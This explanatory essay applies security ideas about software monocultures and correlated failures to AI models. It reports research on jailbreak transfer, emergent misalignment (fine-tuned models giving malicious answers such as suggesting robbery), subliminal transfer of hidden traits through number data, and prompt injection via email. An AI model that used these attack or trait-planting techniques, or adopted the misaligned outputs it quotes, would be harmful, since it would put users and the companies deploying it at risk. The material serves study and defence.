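Gunderloy also argued that an organisation is safer with one kind of web server than with eight, because skilled security staff are scarce. The US Air Force faced a similar question in 2007, when it was planning to put virtually the same operating system and applications on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, wrote up a workshop of experts on the plan. (Fred Schneider is a different person from Bruce Schneier, who wrote about the Storm worm.) Their findings appear in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, which divides attacks into three classes:

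- A configuration attack exploits a weakness that an administrator or user introduced when setting up a machine or installing software.
- A technology attack exploits a programming or design error by the people who built the software.
- A trust attack exploits a network designer's mistaken assumption that another machine or program is trustworthy.

Uniformity helps against configuration attacks because experts can prepare one set of secure settings for everyone. Suppose an organisation has 200 machines and each has a 1% chance of a serious mistake in its settings. If people configure the machines independently, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With a single shared configuration, the chance is 1%, and probably less if experts have checked it, although a mistake would then affect all 200 machines.

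Uniformity makes technology attacks worse, as in the usual monoculture argument, because every machine has the same programming errors.

Variety can increase the risk from trust attacks. Computers in one organisation often trust each other more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who controls one can use it to reach the rest. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of knowing a usable flaw in any given operating system. The chance of getting in is 10% if the organisation uses one system, but 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, if it uses five unrelated ones. Five systems would limit the damage if the machines did not trust each other, but if they do, the organisation is about four times as likely to lose everything. The report's remedy is to give each program only the permissions it needs, so that a break-in on one machine gives the attacker little power over the others.

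The workshop concluded that the Air Force should go ahead with uniform desktops, mainly because its experts believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind. They had no data to confirm this, though the report suggests that the National Security Agency probably did. The report also warns that once administrators fix the settings, attackers will turn to software errors and misplaced trust. Attackers have little reason to try these subtler methods while an easy one works. Under the target-choice rule, reducing the easiest attack's chance of success makes the next one more attractive. A record of past attacks can therefore make a uniform network look safer than it will be.

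### Making identical programs different

Schneider recommends artificial diversity against the technology attacks that a uniform network attracts. This means automatically making random changes to copies of a program so that they differ internally but do the same job. The best-known method varies where each copy keeps things in the computer's memory, because many attacks depend on knowing those locations. An attack designed for one layout usually fails on another, crashing the program before the attack can do anything else. Windows Vista already had this protection for the operating system and Windows XP did not, so the workshop urged the Air Force to move to Vista quickly.

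An attack designed for one of 256 equally likely layouts would work on about 39 of 10,000 machines. The Air Force could still use the same product everywhere, with the same settings and training, but a single attack would no longer work on every copy. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, call this combination "a very sensible defense" and say the usual warnings about software monocultures are oversimplified.

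Artificial diversity only makes break-ins less likely, and most of the other 9,961 machines in the example might still crash. A crash is usually better than a break-in, but not for an air force that needs its command systems running during a battle. Data from a crash may also reveal the secret layout to the attacker. Different layouts make programs harder to debug, and researchers have defeated some of the schemes.

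Random layouts also don't help when the flaw is in what a program is supposed to do. If a standard for web-based email lets messages run downloaded code, every program that follows the standard will run that code, however different the programs are inside. Schneider therefore considers a successful standard a monoculture, even when many companies write their own software for it.

In 2012 ;login:'s editor, Rik Farrow, wrote that random layouts and other defences in Windows since Vista had done little to curb malicious software. This is weak evidence that the defences failed, since there might have been even more malicious software without them, but it fits the prediction that attackers would change their approach. Flashback, for example, relied partly on persuading Mac users that they were updating a familiar program.

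### The same three attacks on a deployed model

Schneider's classes also apply to a foundation model that a company has deployed. The permissions and standing instructions that the company gives the model are equivalent to a configuration. A shop might let a customer-service assistant issue refunds of any size when it meant to set a limit of £50. Many small shops would make fewer such mistakes if they all used one carefully tested set of permissions, just as the Air Force benefited from sharing settings.

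For a foundation model, the equivalent of a technology attack is an attack on its learned behaviour, such as an input that makes it ignore its developer's safety rules. Every copy of the model shares the weakness, as with a flaw in Windows.

Artificial diversity helps much less, though. Randomising the memory layout of the computer that runs the model may protect that computer from a break-in, but the weights produce the same behaviour wherever the computer stores them. Many systems choose a model's words partly at random, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. But every copy has the same probabilities, so this doesn't make one customer's copy resistant to an attack that works on another's. A defence would have to change how the model responds to the attack without spoiling its ordinary answers, which is much harder than moving a program around in memory.

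Trust attacks arise when a model handles material from outsiders. An assistant that sorts email has to process messages from strangers, and some of those messages may contain instructions. If the designer assumed that the model would treat all incoming text only as information, an outsider may be able to influence what the assistant does. The harm depends heavily on the assistant's permissions, so one that can only suggest a folder for each message can do much less damage than one that can also send money.

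Using models from several developers could increase this risk. Suppose a company has five models that pass work to each other and accept each other's messages without checking them. An attacker who misleads any one of them may be able to affect the rest, as in a network of different kinds of computers. The system would be safer if the models checked each other's work and had separate permissions, but the benefit would come from how the company connected them as well as from their variety.

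The boundaries between the classes are less clear for language models than for desktop computers. Whether a model follows an instruction hidden in an email depends on its training (technology) and on the designer's decision to give it unfiltered email (trust). A company may be able to fix the problem by changing the design even if the developer can't fix the model.

Hosting adds a shared target besides the model itself. Schneider warned the Air Force that if it ran many servers on one physical machine, an attacker who took over the software separating them would control them all. Similarly, a company that hosts a model may serve thousands of customers through one system, and a break-in there could affect all of them even if the model had no flaws.

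### Attacks that work on separately trained models

A software attack can depend heavily on details. The Slapper worm exploited a flaw in OpenSSL that existed on many kinds of computer, but it worked only on a particular combination of software and chip. With AI models, an input built to make one fail sometimes makes another fail too, even if different people trained the second model and the two share no code or weights. Researchers call this transfer.

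Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories such as dogs and cats, choose the wrong category. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) suggested that these changes affect real patterns in the pictures that classifiers can use but people can't see. Many researchers had regarded the errors as quirks of a particular classifier or accidents of its training.

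They define a feature as any number you can calculate from a picture, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose the two categories are labelled +1 and −1. A feature is useful if, on average, multiplying it by the correct label gives a positive number. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed in each picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, or fragile. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will use fragile features as readily as robust ones.

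To test the idea, the researchers changed ordinary training pictures slightly so that an existing classifier put each one in a different category, then labelled each picture with that category. To a person, the new labels would look wrong, with dogs labelled as cats. The researchers trained new classifiers from scratch on these pictures and tested them on normal pictures with correct labels. If the small changes had been meaningless quirks of the original classifier, the new classifiers should have learned nothing useful.

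In one version of the experiment they chose each new label at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, every picture of a dog was labelled "cat". They used two collections of pictures, CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and a restricted version of the larger ImageNet. The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy on normal pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
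|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so even the lowest score is far better than chance. The fixed-rule results are more convincing than the random-label results. A classifier that learned what dogs visibly look like from the fixed-rule pictures would have learned to call them cats and would have got normal dogs wrong, so its correct answers had to come from the fragile features. With random labels, a little information from the visible features can leak into the training set, although a follow-up study found that the effect was small.

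The researchers also tried the reverse, making a training set that kept mainly the features used by a classifier trained to resist such changes. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that was also fairly resistant. The weakness therefore came at least partly from the data, so a different network design would not necessarily remove it.

This gives a simple explanation of transfer. If two developers train classifiers on similar pictures, the classifiers are likely to learn some of the same fragile features, and a change that exploits those features can fool both. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had made using a single original classifier. Attacks on the original classifier most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. Five designs are a small sample, but the pattern is what the explanation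 predicts.

Such errors can also arise without shared features. Ilyas and colleagues mention work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed changes to pictures that fooled one classifier but not others, and from which a new classifier could not learn to sort normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these errors "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one set of weights. A second model is a good defence against a blind spot because it probably doesn't have the same one, but it is a much poorer defence against an attack on features that both models learned.

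Image classifiers from 2019 are very different from today's language models, but in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open-weight language models and found that jailbreaks are more likely to transfer between models with similar internal representations.

Transfer changes N in the target-choice rule. Suppose 600 businesses use model A and 400 use model B, and an attack always works on the model it targets. Without transfer, an attack on A reaches 600 businesses and an attack on B reaches 400. If attacks have a 50% chance of transferring, the expected numbers rise to 800 for A and 700 for B. B is now almost as good a starting point as A, and may be better if it is easier to attack. A business that chose B because fewer people used it would gain very little protection.

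## Copies, descendants and rivals of a model

How much one model's failure reveals about another depends on whether the two are exact copies, descend from a common ancestor or were trained separately.

### Same weights, different surroundings

Two downloads of an open-weight model can match to the last digit, whereas cloned potatoes pick up mutations and grow in different soils. Even identical copies of a model can answer the same question differently, because their answers also depend on the products they run in. Most products give the model a system prompt, a standing instruction that it receives before the user's message. They may also supply documents from a company's files or let the model use tools such as a calculator.

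A system prompt can greatly change a model's answers, even when its weights stay the same. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B in a way that made it favour wolves. When the system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, as it had during fine-tuning, 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals contained the word "wolf". When the prompt identified the same fine-tuned model as Qwen, 0.9% did.

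The Storm worm infected only a small fraction of the computers it could have, which Schneier attributes to differences in the computers' environments and to quick patching. By the same reasoning, a thousand companies that use one model are less exposed than they look, because some will have filters that block a harmful input and others will have staff who check the answers.

This is less comforting when the flaw shows up in ordinary work. A firewall can block a worm without interrupting the computer's normal use, but if a model misreads a common date format, a company can't block documents with such dates without blocking its own invoices. Having many different set-ups helps only if they include something that catches that mistake.

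Running a model in a different setting can also hide a flaw. Anyone who tested the model that preferred wolves only with the Qwen prompt would have noticed nothing odd, but the preference was still in the weights, and another company's prompt could have revealed it.

Copies of a model tend to make the same errors even when their words are sampled at random. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of error on a tenth of questions and a 1% chance on the rest. Each copy is then wrong 9.9% of the time. If two firms put the same question to their copies, both get a wrong answer 8.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.01²), compared with about 1% if the errors were independent. Sampling can help the second firm avoid the first firm's error only on questions where the model's answer varies between attempts.

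### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and a small, specialised training set can affect much more than the behaviour it covers. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, while a version fine-tuned on secure code did not. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

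How often it happened depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still remarkable for a model whose training examples were all about code.

Training on incorrect advice can also cause emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with insecure code, then tried incorrect advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight produced more misalignment than the code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

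Wang and colleagues explain this with "personas". A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and deliberately giving wrong answers fits some of those characters better than it fits a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on wrong answers therefore strengthens those characters, including their other traits. They found a pattern of internal activity they labelled a toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages with recurring stories about villains and domination.

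*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues instead that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. In support, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that were best aligned at the start worsened the most. But Wang and colleagues also saw the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of that training can't be the whole explanation.

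Later studies found that some models are much more susceptible than others. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, each twice with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned with one seed but not the other, although the base model and the examples were the same.

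In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), the change as a share of the largest possible increase. A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Qwen's low score may reflect the fine-tuning method, which left part of that model's unusual design unchanged. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its score.

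Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between model size and susceptibility, and their most susceptible model had only 14 billion weights. The training data probably explain much of the apparent conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions from the original research. Bad advice seems to affect smaller models much more than insecure code does.

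Equally misaligned models can misbehave in different ways. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on those eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. A company that knew only the overall rate could guard against dangerous advice when its model's main problem was deception.

There are also signs that a parent model partly determines where its descendants will go wrong. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned from one base on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside those fields. The researchers also took pairs of good and bad answers written by the medical model and measured how likely each model was to give them. In nine of ten test pairs, each of the three had moved towards the bad answer. In *What Shapes Emergent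 Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50% of the variation in how badly it would do on different questions afterwards.

A safety test on the parent would not reveal the problem, because the parent behaves well until someone fine-tunes it. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early, when the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Both remedies depend on someone testing the fine-tuned model for behaviour it was never meant to learn.

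### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Most experiments on emergent misalignment train a model on answers written by another AI model, so the new model might also pick up the other model's habits. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by using chemistry answers that people wrote on a website where readers vote on answers. Training on the lowest-rated answers still caused broad misalignment. Oddly, training on the highest-rated ones did too, though to a lesser extent.

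Their precaution was sensible. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues had reported subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
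4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies, without telling it anything about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often outputs "cat". An example with two weights, a and b, shows how this could happen. Suppose both weights start at 0, the model's answer to a number question is a + b, and its tendency to output "cat" is a. Raising a to 1 creates the teacher, and also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. The student, a fresh copy of the original model, is then trained to match that answer. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training raises them equally until each is 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's tendency to output "cat", although it was trained only on numbers.

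In a model with a different starting point, the weights that produce the number answers may have nothing to do with cats, in which case the same training would not change its animal preferences. Cloud and colleagues gave a more general mathematical version of this argument, and their attempts to pass traits between models with different starting points failed.

Several later experiments also suggest that a shared origin matters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The student based on Qwen named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while the one based on Meta's Llama did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

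Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student with the same base model got better at counting letters by training on those answers. A student with a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on the answers, almost the same as before. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

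A shared origin is not strictly necessary, however. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did. For those students, it also gives the median rise in the probability of naming that animal, in percentage points.

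| What teacher and student share | Pythia: share of students | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: share of students | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

(For Pythia, "training data" means the order of the data, since all the models trained on the same text.)

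Sharing the whole model makes by far the largest difference in both families. Sharing only the starting weights helps in Pythia but not in OLMo, where unrelated models did about as well. The two-weight example therefore explains part of the result, but the preference must pass between models with different starting weights by some other mechanism.

Whether preferences pass from one model to another also depends on the form of the training data. In one common kind of distillation, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, which provides much more information than the chosen word alone. Tang and colleagues found that, with this method, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, a teacher built on a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built on the student's own base model. They also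 cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary sentences, even after researchers had filtered out explicit references to them.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, a model acquired a preference for wolves from number lists. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained all the weights, but in a much smaller model that had never been trained as a chat assistant. LoRA is therefore not essential, though the effect may still be fragile in the larger models that people use.

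Distillation resembles the spread of T cytoplasm through the corn crop in one respect, because a trait can enter products that look unrelated. But the cytoplasm passed on its weakness every time. When models train on lists of numbers generated by another model, that model's hidden preferences pass strongly to its own copies and only weakly, if at all, to most other models. The versions of Llama that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are harder to judge. They had a different base from R1, but they trained on its written reasoning, which can carry more than numbers can.

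### The same recipe with a different seed

Two models trained on the same data with the same method can still behave differently if their random seeds differ. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed this with BERT, an early language model from Google. They fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that produces the answer.

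All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences whose subject and object had been swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, and a model that only checks whether the same words appear will get this wrong. This shortcut rarely gave wrong answers on the training examples, so chance largely determined how far each version relied on it.

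These models were siblings, since all of them started from the same trained BERT, and on ordinary sentences they were very alike. All 100 got the same 526 of the 9,815 test examples wrong, about a third of the mistakes that a typical version made. If their errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no example that all of them got wrong. (Some of the 526 had doubtful labels, so the models were not always at fault.)

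In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in models that shared no training run. They trained 50 image classifiers from scratch with different random seeds. Accuracy on the usual test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated pictures. On average, a pair of classifiers disagreed on 16% of the usual pictures and 51% of pictures of objects in unusual positions and settings.

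They also fine-tuned 30 versions of a larger classifier from a single starting point. Pairs of these versions disagreed about only 6% of the usual pictures and 25% of the unusual ones. The shared starting point probably explains some of the increase in agreement, but the larger models were also more accurate, which limits how often they can disagree.

In a medical example from the same research, ten models for detecting eye disease differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. They performed similarly on images from the cameras used in training, but their performance varied more on images from a new type of camera. A hospital with that camera could not have relied on another hospital's good results, even if both had bought models made the same way.

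Copies of a current model can still perform differently when fine-tuned with different random seeds. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in its training data, but by 8.57 points on a more varied collection of speakers. The version that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the more varied collection. More varied training data reduced the differences between seeds but did not remove them.

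*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of closely and distantly related models. Language models are first trained at length on general text, a stage called pretraining, and then more briefly to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues took 75 pretrained models, made from 25 collections of text with three random seeds for each, and put each model through the second stage twice. They then measured how often each of the 150 finished models failed to refuse about 3,200 prompts designed to get round its safety training.

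Two models from the same pretraining run had almost the same weak points, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates across the prompts after correcting for random sampling. When the models had the same pretraining text but different seeds, the correlation was 0.811. Using a different collection of text lowered it only a little further, to 0.779. The researchers also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own computers, but the new model was barely more similar to the original than a model with a different seed. Retraining with the same seed doesn't reproduce a model as copying its file does, because tiny differences in how computers carry out arithmetic can build up over a long run.

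The near-identical twins are consistent with the wide variation among BERT's siblings on swapped sentences, because a correlation measures whether the same prompts are difficult for both models, not whether the models fail equally often. The second training stage accounted for about 19% of the variation in the overall failure rate, even though it hardly changed which prompts were hardest. That stage also included many examples of harmful requests, whereas BERT's training examples left performance on the swapped sentences largely to chance.

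All of these models had a billion weights or fewer, and larger ones may differ less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models with different seeds as training went on. The models became less alike early in training. The larger ones later became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. However, agreement on the next word in ordinary text doesn't guarantee agreement on strange inputs, as the classifiers with matching test scores show.

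When a company has several related systems, a failure in one is good evidence, but not proof, that the others share it. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of attack prompts that worked best against each model. Those prompts worked 99% as often on the model's twin and 93% as often on a model with the same pretraining text but a different pretraining seed. The best method of attack stayed the same less often, for 67% of twins and 27% of models with different pretraining seeds, so a defence built around one model's worst weakness may miss another's.

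Passing a test is weaker evidence about a model's relatives than failing one. A model may pass every test and then become misaligned when someone fine-tunes it on bad car advice. A sibling with the same score on the usual test may still fail on images from an unfamiliar camera or speech in an unfamiliar accent. Each fine-tuned version needs its own tests, including tests on subjects that its new training data didn't cover.

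## Why separately built models make the same mistakes

Two models can fail on the same inputs even if they share no weights, base model or teacher. Engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed, when they tried to make software more reliable by asking several teams to write the same program without contacting each other. The finished programs ran side by side, and the system used whichever answer most of them gave. Keeping the teams apart doesn't make the programs' failures independent. If it did, two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would both fail on the same run only once in a million.

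### Hard inputs and joint failures

Separately built models make the same mistakes because some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed this for software. It treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that people might write for the job. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the share of those programs that would fail on it. Two isolated teams make two separate draws, so the chance that both programs fail on a given input x is θ(x) × θ(x).

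Nobody knows which input will arrive next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which gives:

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the chance of both failing would be just (average θ)². The actual chance also includes the variance of θ, which can't be negative. So on average two programs fail together at least as often as independence would predict, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult.

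Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and programs fail on them 1% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and programs fail on them half the time. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.059², or about 0.35%, of inputs. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%, which is about seven times as high. Almost all of these joint failures happen on the hard inputs.

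When one program fails on a new input, the chance that the input is hard rises from 10% to about 85% (0.05/0.059). The other program's chance of failing on it then rises from 5.9% to about 43%, even though the two teams never communicated. Adding a third program only halves the rate at which all the programs fail together, from 2.5% to about 1.25%, because it too has an even chance of failing on each hard input. If failures were independent, it would cut that rate by a factor of 17.

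In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working alone from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once.

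About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but several students tested for only one of these. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so copying between classmates can't easily explain them. When the researchers asked which parts of the job had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

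Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that in this model an input's difficulty, θ, depends on how people develop the programs as well as on the input itself. An input that programmers with one kind of training mishandle may give no trouble to programmers with another. A high θ can therefore mean that almost anyone would mishandle the input, or only that people who all work in the same way would.

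If two systems come from different processes, A and B, the formula changes slightly. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give it as:

P(both fail) = (average θA) × (average θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both systems, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If A and B have the same failure rates as before, but a different tenth of the inputs is hard for each, they both fail on the same input only about 0.11% of the time, less than a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent.

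Littlewood and Strigini distinguish "separation", which only stops teams from influencing each other, from "forced diversity", which makes them use different methods. Separation can at best make the teams' failures independent, while forced diversity could in principle do better. Competition gives AI companies a reason to keep their methods secret from each other, which is a form of separation, but it doesn't force them to use different methods.

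### What rival developers have in common

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests that rival companies' models may make similar errors because their data overlaps, their network designs are similar, and they are trained on people's ratings of answers. Distillation is another possible reason.

The effect of overlapping data depends on what developers train models to do with it. Suppose hundreds of websites have copied the same wrong date for a battle, and only a few have the right one. Two developers who each collect a large part of the web will both pick up many copies of the mistake. If both train their models to predict the next word, the training rewards the most common date, whether or not it is correct. Changing the random seed won't help, because the mistake is still in the data.

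Later training can also add errors. Many developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then train it to give answers that get high ratings. If raters at every company prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, all the resulting models may be too confident. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers, passes on errors more directly. The new model will learn some of the other model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has used distillation.

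To measure the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained small sets of simple models, with each model in a set predicting something different about the same person. In one case, using US census data, the models predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The researchers trained the models in some sets on the same records, and the models in other sets on separate records from the same source. They then counted the people that every model in a set was wrong about, and divided by the number expected if the errors were independent. For example, if two models with independent errors would both be wrong about 4% of people, and both are actually wrong about 6%, the score is 1.5.

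Sets of models trained on identical records generally scored higher than the other sets, across three datasets and four types of model. Their error rates were almost the same, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. The scores for racial groups also differed little, because the models were failing the same individuals more than the same groups.

There were exceptions, and the gap between the two kinds of training set closed as the amount of data grew, because two large samples from the same source are much alike even when they contain different records. For the same reason, two developers who each collect much of the public web may gain little variety from having different pages.

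In the experiments with foundation models, the researchers used three methods to train models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some from scratch on the photographs. For the others, they started from CLIP, a foundation model for images and text, and either trained a simple classifier on top of it without changing its weights or fine-tuned the whole model. The models trained from scratch had the most similar errors, although the researchers had expected them to have the least similar because they had no foundation model in common.

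The researchers tentatively suggest that the models trained from scratch learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs because they had seen nothing else, while CLIP's much larger training set kept the models built on CLIP from doing so. If so, models that share a foundation model can make less similar errors than models trained from scratch on the same small dataset.

Among the models built on CLIP, those that kept its weights unchanged made more similar errors than the fine-tuned ones, as expected. Tests on text with another foundation model, RoBERTa, showed the same pattern. But models adapted with a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged made errors about as similar as those of fully fine-tuned models. The number of weights two models share is therefore a poor predictor of how often they fail together.

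### Agreement on wrong answers

These were small models with narrow jobs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of language models using their published answers to multiple-choice questions. The answers came from two leaderboards, one on the model-sharing website Hugging Face and the other Stanford University's HELM. Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

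| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models choose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that choose among them at random will agree a third of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so the expected figure there is lower. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than expected by chance, and so did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

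Kim and colleagues then estimated what made some pairs of models agree more than others. On HELM, sharing a company added only about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement. Agreement rose by about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, even if they came from different companies. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6, compared with 5 for the same increase in accuracy. A buyer who chose two of the most accurate models on HELM from different companies would therefore have had less variety than they might have expected.

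In one unusual case on the HELM leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Such close agreement looks more like the result of a hidden connection, or a mistake in the leaderboard's records, than of two models happening to learn the same things.

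They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, for a simulation of hiring, and the models' errors were again correlated.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar link between accuracy and agreement with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

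The expected agreement is how often two unconnected models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.39. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model split 51 to 49 between two answers counts as close to one split 49 to 51.

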